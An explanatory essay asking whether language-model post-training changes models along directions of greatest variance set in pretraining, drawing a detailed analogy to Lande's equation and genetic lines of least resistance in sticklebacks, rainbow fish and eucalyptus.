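# Does post-training change language models along directions set in pretraining?

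## The question and how it can be measured

A genetic line of least resistance is the combination of traits in which a population has the most heritable variation. Natural selection can act only on existing variation, so a population adapting to new conditions should tend, at least at first, to change along that line. *Adaptive Radiation Along Genetic Lines of Least Resistance* (Schluter, 1996) tested this on sticklebacks and other vertebrates by measuring the angle between the line, labelled gmax, and the direction in which related species had diverged.

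A similar question arises for large language models. Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then train it further to answer questions, decline some requests or work through mathematics. This further training could in principle change the model in any direction, or it could change it mainly along the directions in which it already varies most. If it does the latter, measurements taken before the further training would help predict which changes are easy to make.

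### The stages of training

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009.

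Post-training is all the training that follows, and it relies on a handful of methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers. A training example might pair the question "Who was US president in 2006?" with the answer "George W. Bush."
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's choices between pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning then makes highly scored answers more probable.
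- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts a program in place of the human judge. The model attempts 17 × 24 several times, the program compares each result with 408, and training reinforces the attempts that match.

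Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document a complete training pipeline in *Olmo 3*. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, added two shorter stages of base training, and then applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. For the 32-billion-parameter model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9. Separately, they ran RLVR directly on a base model. They released the checkpoints (saved weights) from every stage. Releases like this make it possible for outsiders to study the question. For instance, *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus models from stage to stage.

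Ettinger and colleagues mixed instruction data and written-out reasoning into a late stage of base training to prepare the model for post-training. If post-training turns out to reuse directions in the base model, the developers may have put some of them there for that purpose.

### Weights, activations and their main directions

An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer for a given token. Most of the model's weights are in matrices, and each matrix multiplies an activation to produce another vector. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) turns (1, 2) into (0, 3). The weights stay the same while the model runs, even though the activations differ from token to token. The weight update, written ΔW, is the difference between a matrix before and after post-training.

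Suppose four tokens produce the activations (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). Each coordinate has a variance of 2.5. The covariance of the two coordinates, which is the average product of their deviations from their means, is 2, so when one is high the other tends to be high too. The points therefore vary most along the diagonal (1, 1), where the variance is 4.5, compared with 0.5 along (1, −1). The diagonal is the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, and it accounts for 90% of the total variance. It is also the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Biologists compute gmax the same way from the G matrix, which holds the additive genetic variances and covariances of a set of traits. "Additive" refers to the part that offspring inherit predictably from their parents.

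The singular value decomposition factors a matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, whereas principal components describe a cloud of points. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the singular values in Σ are the factors by which the matrix stretches each input direction. The matrix above stretches (1, −1) by 3 and (1, 1) by only 1, so its leading singular direction is (1, −1), along which the four activations hardly vary. In a trained model, a matrix might instead stretch its inputs most along the directions where they vary most, so that its leading singular directions match the principal components. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) considered this likely in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* but did not test it directly.

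### Where a line of least resistance could lie

Evolutionary biologists look in the space of traits. A language model offers at least five places to look:

- Activations, where the main directions are the principal components of what the base model computes on a range of text.
- Weight matrices, where they are the leading singular directions.
- The tangent kernel, a matrix that records how a small gradient step on one example changes the model's output on another. Its large modes are the patterns of output change that training produces fastest.
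- Behaviour. Researchers can run a model on many prompts, or have it play many roles, and find the main axes along which its answers or its average activations differ.
- Curvature, meaning how steeply the loss (the training error) on old text rises as the weights move away from where they are. Along low-curvature directions the weights can move a long way while old behaviour barely changes.

The variance of activations depends on the coordinates used for the hidden layer. Picozzi (2026) points out in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* that one can apply any invertible linear change to these coordinates and undo it in the next layer. This leaves the outputs identical but changes the distances between activations and, generally, the principal components. Biologists face the same problem with the units in which they measure traits.

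The more serious difficulty is that low-curvature weight directions can be the ones that act on low-variance activation directions. Suppose we slightly alter how the toy matrix responds to inputs along (1, 1), where activations vary a lot. The mean squared change in the output is 4.5 times the squared size of the alteration. The same alteration along (1, −1) gives a factor of 0.5, nine times less. Merullo and colleagues use a general version of this relationship. They approximate the curvature of a weight component that links an input direction to an output direction as the mean squared activation along the input direction times the mean squared gradient along the output direction, so for a given gradient, smaller activations mean lower curvature.

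According to *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the damage that a small fine-tuning change does to old performance depends on the squared distance the weights move, multiplied by the curvature in that direction. Training under pressure to preserve old behaviour should therefore favour the directions in which activations vary least.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that RLVR does something of this kind, with updates that steer away from the leading singular directions and into low-curvature ones. Their "low-resistance pathway" consists of the weights with the smallest magnitudes, which is nearly the reverse of what Schluter meant by the phrase. Measuring curvature would have taken too much computation, so they used the largest entries of a low-rank approximation to each matrix as a proxy. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised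 Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives some support for this proxy, reporting a strong overlap between leading singular directions and the directions to which the loss is most sensitive.

So a study that finds weight updates avoiding the leading singular directions doesn't necessarily contradict one that finds activations shifting along their first principal component. Both can even be true of the same update, because a weight update has separate input and output directions. An update to the toy matrix could respond to inputs along (1, −1), where the matrix has little effect, and add its output along the direction in which the next layer's activations vary most.

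### Two claims

The first claim, reuse, is that post-training works with directions that already have a function in the base model and does not build new ones. The second, preference, is that among existing directions, post-training favours those with the highest variance. Reuse can hold even if preference fails, though people often conflate the two. For example, a base model may have a direction for replying in verse that contributes almost nothing to its overall variance. If post-training makes the model reply in verse by amplifying that direction, it reuses an existing direction, but not a high-variance one.

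Evidence about reuse may also have no bearing on preference. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) took the difference between a model's average activations on true and on false statements and treated it as a truthfulness direction. The base and post-trained models' truthfulness directions had a high cosine similarity, but their directions for refusing harmful requests did not. These results are evidence for reuse of the truthfulness direction and against reuse of the refusal direction. To learn anything about preference, one would also need to know how much of the base model's variance lies along each direction, and then whether change concentrates on the high-variance directions across the whole ranking.

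### Scoring overlap

The basic score for two directions a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = |a·b| / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The absolute cosine between two directions is 1 when they lie on the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. It ignores the sign because principal components and singular vectors have no natural sign. Suppose post-training shifts the average activation in the toy example by (3, 1). The cosine with the first principal component is 0.89, an angle of about 27°. The squared cosine, 0.80, is the share of the shift's squared length that the component captures. Squaring is useful for small cosines, which can make the overlap seem larger than it is, since a cosine of 0.3 corresponds to a share of only 9%.

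For a set of k perpendicular directions, the shares can be added. Zhu and colleagues compare two such sets using principal angles, whose cosines are the singular values of U₀ᵀU₊, where the columns of U₀ and U₊ are the k leading singular vectors before and after training. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) instead writes all of ΔW in the basis of the original matrix's singular vectors, plus a remainder outside the space that the original matrix used. Diagonal entries change how strongly the matrix stretches its existing directions, and off-diagonal entries connect existing input directions to different existing output directions. Reuse is therefore a matter of degree, since changing the strength of an old pathway is more literally reuse than combining parts of two old pathways into a new one.

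None of these scores accounts for how much variance each direction has. *MixSD* (2026) does the equivalent for curvature by dividing the average curvature along the actual update by the average over all directions, so a ratio of 1 is the chance level. In models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, this ratio correlated with forgetting at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57, and it was a much better predictor than the size of the update. Replacing curvature with variance gives a direct score for preference. For the toy shift (3, 1), the variance along the shift is 3.7 and the average is 2.5, so the ratio is about 1.5.

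### What chance gives, and why random directions are a weak baseline

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. If we represent them as unit vectors and choose coordinates so that one lies along an axis, their cosine is the other's entry on that axis. The squares of a unit vector's d entries sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d and the typical cosine is about 1/√d. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the same scaling, and *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the limiting distributions of such angles.

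The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. This is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions, a common width for activations, and 0.45 for five traits. Schluter's simulation of random vectors in five traits gave an average angle of about 68°. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports about 88.7° between random low-rank subspaces in roughly 4,000 dimensions.

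Raw cosines from the two fields are therefore not comparable. Chance would produce a cosine of 0.45 between gmax and the divergence of two species, but in 4,096 dimensions the same value is almost thirty times the chance level. In a large model, even a small overlap can easily be statistically significant. A cosine of 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions is more than six times the chance level, but it captures only 1% of the squared length.

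Beating random directions is also weak evidence because activations do not spread evenly through their space. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that the activations of unrelated questions already have an average cosine above 0.90 in several Qwen models. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) took a direction that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic when added to its activations, and compared it with 320 random directions from the full space and 320 from within the first eight principal components. Cosines with the real direction had a standard deviation of 0.014 for the full-space directions, about 1/√d for a space of d ≈ 5,000 dimensions. For directions within the eight components, it was 0.34, close to 1/√8. The real direction must therefore lie largely within those eight dimensions, so almost any other direction drawn from them looks related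 to it.

The random directions from the eight components also had effects similar to the real direction's. Luo and colleagues scaled every direction to disturb the model's output on neutral prompts by about the same amount. The 95th percentile of the effect on sycophancy was 2.3 for fully random directions and 3.8 for random directions inside the eight components, while the real direction's effect was 4.2. The real direction still had a larger effect than all 640 random directions, but the gap was much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

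Picozzi measured how far different model families share the leading eigenvectors of their output geometry, and the results show the same effect more strongly. The raw overlap was 0.698, compared with 0.025 for shuffled data and 0.636 for a baseline with displacements of matching size. The matched baseline leaves about 9% of the overlap to explain, whereas the shuffled data leaves nearly all of it.

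*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the leading singular vectors of the weights hardly rotate during fine-tuning, and attributes this mainly to updates that are small relative to the original weights. A random update of the same size might rotate these vectors almost as little, so their stability is poor evidence that training changed the model along them. A suitable baseline is a random ΔW of the same size added to the same pretrained model, along with the shift in activations it causes in later layers.

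## Why change should follow existing variation, and when it should not

Selection can change a trait only as far as individuals differ in it, and gradient descent can change an output only as far as the weights affect it. In both cases, the change is the direction of improvement multiplied by a matrix, which turns it towards the matrix's leading eigenvectors. This is the theoretical basis for the preference claim, and it also shows when to expect no preference.

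### Two equations with the same form

Let z̄ be the average values of several traits in a population. Each entry of the selection gradient β is the slope of log mean fitness against one trait's average, with the others held fixed. Individuals with more of a favoured trait leave more offspring, and they bring along whatever other traits they have. Selection within a generation therefore shifts the averages by Pβ, where P is the covariance matrix of the traits as measured. Offspring inherit only the additive genetic part of this shift, so the change between generations is

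Δz̄ = Gβ

Russell Lande published this equation in 1979. Arnold, Pfrender and Jones (2001) list its assumptions in *The adaptive landscape as a conceptual bridge between micro- and macroevolution*. The traits and their heritable parts follow normal distributions, more than a few genes affect each trait, and no single gene explains most of the variance. Simple extrapolation over many generations also requires G to stay constant.

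For a neural network, let f be the list of its outputs on some inputs, θ its weights and L the loss. The Jacobian J is a table of slopes, with one row for each output and one column for each weight. A gradient step of size η changes the weights by −ηJᵀ∇L, where ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. A small change in the weights changes the outputs by J times that amount, so

Δf ≈ −ηJJᵀ∇L = −ηK∇L

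Here K = JJᵀ is the tangent kernel. It takes the place of G, and −∇L takes the place of β. Each entry of K is the inner product of two outputs' gradients. If two outputs depend on the same weights in similar ways, training one also changes the other.

A language model outputs logits, which are scores for each possible next token before they are converted to probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the change in log-probabilities after one fine-tuning step as −ηAK∇L, plus an error of order η². The matrix A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The formula covers only the first token of a response because whole sequences are more complicated. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) adds up the influence of every training token, weighting each by its residual, the difference between the correct answer and the model's predicted probabilities. If the model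 gave the correct token a probability of 0.3, that token's residual is 0.7. A token the model already predicted with certainty has no influence.

G also resembles K because traits depend on genes much as outputs depend on weights. Let J now hold the slopes of traits against genes, and let C be the covariance matrix of the genes in the population. If the traits respond roughly linearly to small genetic differences, then G = JCJᵀ, as Vanchurin (2026) derives in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*. When the genes vary independently and by equal amounts, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, so G is proportional to JJᵀ, like K.

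For example, suppose one unit of gene 1 adds 1 to trait 1 and 0.8 to trait 2, while one unit of gene 2 adds 0.6 to trait 2 alone. The rows of J are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). If both genes have a variance of 1, each trait also has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The tangent kernel of a network with two weights, two outputs and the same slopes is identical to this matrix of trait variances and covariances.

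### A worked example

The leading eigenvector of this matrix, gmax, is the diagonal (1, 1), with a variance of 1.8. The other eigenvector is (1, −1), with a variance of 0.2.

Suppose selection favours higher values of trait 1 and ignores trait 2, so the selection gradient is β = (1, 0). This gradient is 45° from gmax, but the response is (1, 0.8), which is about 6° from gmax. Any selection gradient within 83° of gmax produces a response that is closer to gmax than to the other eigenvector.

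A trait can even move against selection. With β = (1, −0.5), selection favours lower values of trait 2, but the response is (0.6, 0.3), so trait 2 rises. Fitness still improves, because the gain of 0.6 from trait 1 outweighs the loss of 0.15 from trait 2.

Selection exactly along an eigenvector produces a response in the same direction. The response to (1, 1) is (1.8, 1.8) and the response to (1, −1) is (0.2, −0.2), so the first is nine times larger. Selection can therefore produce change along a low-variance direction, but the change is slow.

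### The path and the endpoint

Selection does not usually push in one direction forever. Suppose the optimum is fixed at (1, 0), the population starts at (0, 0), and β always equals the remaining distance to the optimum. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes 18% of the remaining distance along gmax and 2% along the other eigenvector. After 10 steps, about 14% of the initial distance remains along gmax and 82% along the other eigenvector. The distance along the other eigenvector takes 98 steps to fall to 14%.

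| Steps | Trait 1 | Trait 2 | Angle between total change and gmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 6° |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 12° |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 24° |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 41° |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 45° |

Trait 2 starts at its optimum, rises to about 0.35, and then comes back. Arnold and colleagues describe the same kind of curved path, which in a large population still ends at the peak if conditions don't change. The bias affects the path and speed of change, but not necessarily the endpoint. The measured overlap with gmax therefore depends on the number of steps. For the same population heading for the same optimum, the overlap is strong after 10 steps, but after 300 it is no greater than the target implies. Other things being equal, a short post-training run should overlap more with the leading directions than a long one.

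The endpoint can still depend on G. A population can't move in a direction with zero genetic variance, and if the optimum keeps moving, the population may never catch up along a low-variance direction. If there are several fitness peaks, a curved path may lead to a different peak than a straight one.

For fine-tuning, the most important exception is an output that has no target. Suppose we train output 1 of the toy network to rise from 0 to 1 and put no loss on output 2. Gradient descent raises weight 1 by 1 and doesn't change weight 2, so output 2 ends at 0.8. The total change is (1, 0.8), which stays 6° from the leading direction however long training continues, because no loss pushes output 2 back.

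### Spillover onto other outputs

Fine-tuning on a handful of examples leaves nearly all of a model's outputs without a target. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a lower bound on how much those other outputs must change. They call the space spanned by the gradients of the fine-tuning outputs the fine-tuning tangent space. Their overlap measure γ is the smallest root-mean-square change in the other outputs, to first order, that a weight movement of length 1 within this space can cause. Up to a constant factor, and with their output scaling set to 1, the theorem is

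mean squared change in other outputs ≥ (γ‖r₀‖ / σ_max)²

where r₀ contains the initial errors on the fine-tuning examples and σ_max is the largest singular value of the Jacobian on those examples. In the toy network, γ is 0.8 and the other two quantities are 1, which gives 0.64, the square of output 2's actual change.

The proof first shows that the weights must move at least a certain distance to fit the new labels, because σ_max limits how much the outputs can change per unit of movement. Almost all of this movement lies in the initial tangent space, since each gradient step is a combination of the examples' gradients, which hardly change during training. Moving in any direction in that space changes the other outputs by at least γ per unit of movement, so fitting the new labels must change them too. The rest of the proof shows that the non-linear errors are too small to cancel this change.

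The theorem assumes a squared-error loss and the lazy regime, in which the tangent kernel hardly changes. It also requires the gradients of the fine-tuning outputs to be linearly independent and the initial errors to be small enough. The bound weakens as the number of examples grows, because γ depends on the worst direction in a space that grows with them. The theorem shows that a local change also changes other behaviour when the two share tangent directions, whether or not those directions have the highest variance, so it doesn't establish that fine-tuning favours the highest-variance directions.

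Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear regression and on a small model with one attention layer. They trained each model on two populations of 80-dimensional inputs, changed the labels of a few examples from one population, and fine-tuned on those examples. They then measured spillover, the resulting change on the other population. When the populations lay near two six-dimensional subspaces, spillover grew with the number of directions the subspaces shared. In another experiment, spillover increased when they raised the other population's variance to as much as 80 times that of the population used for fine-tuning, even though this put its inputs further away.

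Penalizing weight movement made the attention model's weights move much less, but spillover remained large where the overlap was large. According to the theory, this happens because a penalty can shorten a movement without changing its direction. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that overlap could explain why narrow fine-tuning sometimes changes a language model's behaviour broadly, as when a model that learns archaic bird names adopts a 19th-century persona. They did not test this on language models.

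### Where the parallel breaks

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, puts selection and most learning algorithms into one formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is usually the slope of performance, the metric M is a matrix that rescales f, the bias b includes momentum, and ξ is noise. In Lande's equation, M is a covariance matrix. In plain gradient descent, M is ηI, which treats all weight directions equally, and K appears only when we convert the weight change into a change in outputs.

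Frank derives the formula by rearranging the definition of a change in an average, and states that it is not an empirical hypothesis. Both processes fitting the formula is therefore not evidence that language models change along their main axes. Whether they do depends on what M is and how unequal its eigenvalues are.

Vanchurin makes a more specific comparison, in which genes correspond to weights and traits to the states of neurons. Here, Lande's equation is gradient ascent on fitness, with distances measured by the inverse of the traits' covariance matrix. Which learning algorithm evolution most resembles depends on how that matrix relates to the covariance of the noise in evolution, which nobody has measured. The derivation assumes that, on average, offspring have exactly their parents' traits, so it uses the traits' total covariance where biologists would normally use only the heritable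 part.

G describes actual differences between individuals, whereas K describes how a single model's outputs would change if its weights changed. Selection uses up the variation it acts on, as Frank notes, until mutation or another process restores it. In sexual species, recombination also reshuffles genes every generation and breaks up many of the associations between them. Gradient descent updates a single set of weights, so it has no population variation to deplete or reshuffle.

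K also differs from the covariance of a model's activations, though the two are directly linked in a single linear layer. If we train such a layer with squared error on zero-mean inputs, it learns to respond to each principal component of those inputs at a rate proportional to the component's variance. With the variances of 4.5 and 0.5 from the earlier example, the layer would learn to respond to the diagonal nine times faster than to the other component.

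This preference concerns which inputs the layer uses. The layer's own kernel treats all output directions alike, so any preference for moving the output in a particular direction must come from the targets or from other layers. The theory therefore does not directly predict that post-training shifts activations along their first principal component.

Most developers also use adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. *When Thoughts Become Memory* places this rescaling between the two gradients in the kernel, so K becomes JDJᵀ, where D holds the scale factors. In the toy network with −∇L = (1, −0.5), plain gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (0.6, −0.3) and the outputs in the direction (0.6, 0.3), 18° from the leading eigenvector. Adam's first step moves both weights equally far, so the outputs move in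 the direction (1, 0.2), 34° from that eigenvector. The bias remains in this example but is weaker than K would predict without the rescaling.

Both equations are also linear approximations. Vanchurin calculates the next correction to Lande's equation, which depends on the skewness of the trait distribution and is zero when that distribution is symmetric. In a network, J changes as the weights move, although *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence that the relative influence of training examples on one another stays roughly stable during language-model fine-tuning.

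### What drift and random noise produce

Populations also change without selection. In a population of effective size Nₑ, chance differences in who reproduces shift the trait averages each generation by a random amount with covariance G/Nₑ. These shifts add up, so after t generations the averages of separate populations have covariance

(t/Nₑ)G

Random changes to a network's weights have a similar effect. If every weight receives independent noise with variance σ², the outputs change by J times the noise, and the covariance of that change is σ²JJᵀ = σ²K. Noise with no preferred direction in weight space therefore spreads the outputs mainly along K's leading eigenvectors.

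Selection in random directions produces an even stronger concentration. If β is equally likely to point anywhere, the response Gβ has a covariance proportional to G², because the matrix multiplies β before we take the covariance. For a network with random output gradients, the result is K². The worked example gives:

| Source of change | Covariance of the change, up to scale | Share of squared length along the leading eigenvector | Median angle from it |
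|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction in trait or output space | I | 50% | 45° |
| Drift, or equal random noise in the weights | G or K | 90% | 18° |
| Selection or output gradients in random directions | G² or K² | 99% | 6° |

The median angle under drift is 18°, so an observed angle of 18° would not be evidence against drift, even though it would look like strong evidence against a random direction in trait space. Overlap alone therefore shows neither selection nor constraint. The amount of change can help distinguish them from drift, because drift predicts how far populations should spread as well as in which direction. According to Arnold and colleagues, Michael Lynch rejected a pure drift model in 1990 because species differed too little in their body measurements. For a network, random updates of matching size play the role of drift.

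Change can also follow the leading direction because the target lies along it. Arnold and colleagues describe "selective lines of least resistance", the trait combinations along which fitness falls off most slowly around the optimum. If the optimum tends to move along these lines, populations will follow it. Long periods of stable selection also tend to align G with these lines, which makes it hard to tell whether G or the movement of the optimum explains the direction of change. Similarly, developers might ask for changes that happen to lie along a base model's main axes. Strong overlap would then reflect the training objective and not an obstacle to other changes.

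### Steps that cancel the kernel

The preference for K's leading directions comes from measuring a step's size by how far the weights move. Suppose we instead limit how much the model's output distribution changes, as measured by the KL divergence. For a small step Δθ, the KL divergence is approximately ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher matrix. The step that improves performance most for a given KL divergence is proportional to F⁻¹ times the ordinary gradient, and its direction is called the natural gradient.

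With squared error, F is proportional to JᵀJ. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, show that the weight update becomes −ηJᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹∇L. Multiplying by J gives the change in outputs:

Δf ≈ −ηKK⁻¹∇L = −η∇L

The kernel K cancels, and the outputs move straight towards their targets. In the worked example, a step size of 0.1 would leave 35% of the distance in both modes after 10 steps, instead of 14% in one and 82% in the other. For a language model's probabilities, F also contains a matrix that depends on those probabilities. K still cancels, but this matrix remains.

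The result requires J to have full row rank, meaning that some change in the weights can produce any small combination of output changes. Zhang and colleagues also assume that J stays nearly constant during training. Full rank is plausible for a large model with a few outputs, but it can't hold for every logit in a large batch. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a million tokens have 100 billion logits, which is more than the number of weights in a 32-billion-parameter model. The natural gradient cannot produce an output change that no change in the weights can produce.

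Computing the natural gradient exactly is also impractical, because the number of entries in F is the square of the number of weights. Abrahamsen (2025), in *ISOPO*, approximates it one layer at a time with the update Jᵀ(K + cI)⁻¹A, where K is a small kernel matrix comparing the sampled answers. A lists each answer's advantage, which is how much better it scored than average. The constant c prevents very small eigenvalues from causing huge steps, but it also preserves some of the bias. Setting c to the average eigenvalue, as Abrahamsen did in one experiment, reduces the nine-to-one difference in speed in the worked example to about four to one.

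Abrahamsen trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems. A simpler variant, which rescales each answer's gradient by its estimated effect on the output distribution, raised the test score and reduced the KL divergence from the starting model. Rescaling by the gradient's ordinary length also raised the score but did not reduce the divergence. How a step is measured can therefore affect real training, though Abrahamsen did not measure overlap with K's eigenvectors.

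### How close ordinary reinforcement learning comes

Developers usually run reinforcement learning with simpler methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *JKO-GRPO* (2026) describes them as approximations to a process that moves directly through the space of probability distributions, with KL divergence limiting each step. Abrahamsen likewise treats them as efficient approximations to the natural gradient. If these approximations were close, reinforcement learning should show little of K's bias.

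The algorithms suggest that this approximation is rough. PPO and GRPO replace the KL limit with clipping, and *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes clipping as a switch that turns off the gradient for samples whose probability has moved too far. Clipping changes which samples contribute, but it doesn't multiply the remaining gradient by F⁻¹.

*Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (2025) adds that GRPO takes a single gradient step for each batch of answers. If the model has not changed since it produced those answers, clipping has no effect and the step is an ordinary policy gradient. An explicit KL penalty also has no effect at the very start, because its gradient is zero when the model still equals the reference model. K's bias should therefore largely remain, apart from the optimizer's rescaling.

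Zhu and colleagues' Three-Gate theory of why RLVR updates avoid the leading singular directions also starts from a limit on KL divergence. However, reinforcement learning can stay close to the base model without an explicit limit. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's smaller side effects to training on the model's own current answers, not to KL regularization.

Reinforcement learning would depend on existing variation even with a perfect natural gradient. In the ideal KL-limited step, each answer's probability changes in proportion to its current probability times its advantage. The average of any trait of the answers therefore changes in proportion to that trait's covariance with the advantage. This is the relationship behind Lande's equation, with sampled answers as the individuals. Suppose the length of a model's answers and the number of caveats in them each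 have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If the reward rises linearly with length alone, the first step adds 0.8 units of caveats for every unit of length.

This kind of variation can also affect where training ends up. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that, under certain regularity conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the policy closest to the starting model in KL divergence, among the policies the model can represent that earn full reward. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, and the model can represent any distribution, that policy keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. A base model that solves a problem correctly by algebra 6% of the time and by trial and error 2% of the time would end up using algebra in 75% of its answers. A correct method that had zero probability in the base model would still have zero probability after training.

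## Comparisons between species: does divergence follow the main axis of genetic variance?

Biologists can measure G in a living population and compare gmax with the direction in which related species differ from that population. If genetic variance biases evolution, the angle between these two directions should be small for species that separated recently and larger for those that separated longer ago. Species should also have diverged less where the angle is large. Schluter tested all three predictions.

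### Sticklebacks, birds and mice

Schluter estimated G in an open-water stickleback from Enos Lake on Vancouver Island. He crossed wild fish to produce 67 families, raised the young in aquaria for three months, and measured five traits in parents and offspring, including two of the gill rakers, comb-like projections that help fish trap food. He log-transformed the measurements, corrected them for body size, and estimated each genetic variance or covariance as twice the covariance between parents and offspring. The leading eigenvector of G, gmax, accounted for 71% of the genetic variance.

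He used the first principal component of the average traits of related stickleback populations as the direction of divergence. This component accounted for 80% of the variance among the populations.

| Trait | gmax | Direction of divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Body length | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| Body depth | −0.06 | −0.35 |
| Mouth width | −0.59 | −0.47 |
| Number of gill rakers | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Length of gill rakers | 0.29 | 0.29 |

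The cosine between the two columns is 0.95, an angle of 18°. The angle is far below the 68° that Schluter expected from chance alone, and the uncertainty in gmax is large enough that the true angle could be zero.

He then used published data to make 22 more comparisons. He compared a Galápagos finch with ten related species, the song sparrow with nine, and the collared flycatcher with the pied flycatcher, and he made two comparisons between mice of the genus *Peromyscus*. Comparisons that share a species or part of their ancestry are not independent, so he gave them less weight. The average angle across all 23 comparisons was 35°, though individual angles varied widely. The two flycatchers had diverged in a direction very different from gmax.

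The evidence that the angle grows with time is weak. The angle rose by 73° per unit of genetic distance, with a standard error of 62°, so the data are compatible with no increase. The most distant species were about 0.3 units apart, which Schluter converted to just over four million years. This is the age of the oldest comparisons, and he did not measure how long the bias takes to disappear.

The third prediction was better supported. Species had diverged less where the angle was larger (P = 0.0005), and this remained true after he corrected for their age. But measurement error could explain part of the result. When two species barely differ, small errors in their averages can make the estimated direction of divergence almost random, which pushes the angle towards the value expected by chance.

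Schluter also replaced gmax with the main axis of phenotypic variance, which can be measured without a breeding experiment. The two axes were between 4.5° and 35° apart, depending on the group, but the phenotypic axis predicted divergence almost as well. Its average angle to the direction of divergence was 36°.

### How body size can produce overlap

In the Galápagos finches, gmax is close to an axis of overall body size. If one species is simply larger than another, its wings, legs and beak are all larger, so the direction of divergence has only positive entries and automatically lies fairly near gmax.

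Schluter's chance level of 68° doesn't allow for this. As he describes the simulation, his random vectors had only positive entries, but he measured their angles from an axis representing a single trait. The same vectors would average a little under 40° from an axis along which all five traits increase equally. So an angle of 35° is weak evidence when species differ mainly in size. The stickleback result doesn't have this problem, because he corrected for size and the entries of gmax have mixed signs.

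McGuigan, Chenoweth and Blows (2005), in *Phenotypic Divergence along Lines of Genetic Variance*, studied two species of Australian rainbow fish, each with populations in lakes and streams. In both species, lake fish have independently evolved longer heads and shorter fins along the midline, which is strong evidence of adaptation to still water. They measured 21 distances between points on the body and estimated G from 44 families.

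The main axis of divergence among the eight populations was only 12.9° from the main axis of genetic variance (gmax). Both axes describe body size, but the lake and stream fish differ in shape. Calculated from the published trait weights, the direction of lake–stream adaptation is about 68° from gmax, compared with about 80° expected by chance. The direction of the largest difference among populations in the same type of habitat was much closer to gmax, at about 34°.

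The adaptation instead followed directions with small but measurable genetic variance, which is consistent with reuse but not with preference. The lakes are up to a million years old, so the fish may have had time to reach their optimum whatever the shape of G. McGuigan and colleagues conclude that studies will overestimate constraint on adaptation if they don't separate adaptive divergence from other divergence. Researchers could make the same mistake with a language model if they measured the total change in its activations without isolating the part that produces the trained behaviour.

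### Trees and pupfish

*Eucalyptus globulus*, an Australian forest tree, gives one of the closest matches between divergence and the main axis of genetic variance. In *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance*, Costa e Silva, Potts and Harrison (2020) used 1,857 trees from ten populations, all grown in one field trial so that differences in climate and soil would not distort the comparison. They measured the wood's density, the amount and type of lignin, and the amount of extractives (soluble compounds).

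The main axis of divergence lay 5.9° from gmax (95% confidence interval 2.6° to 11.8°). Individual populations had diverged from their estimated common ancestor at an average angle of 20.3° from gmax, compared with 63.5° expected by chance. Genetic variance along the directions they took was almost three times the average over all directions.

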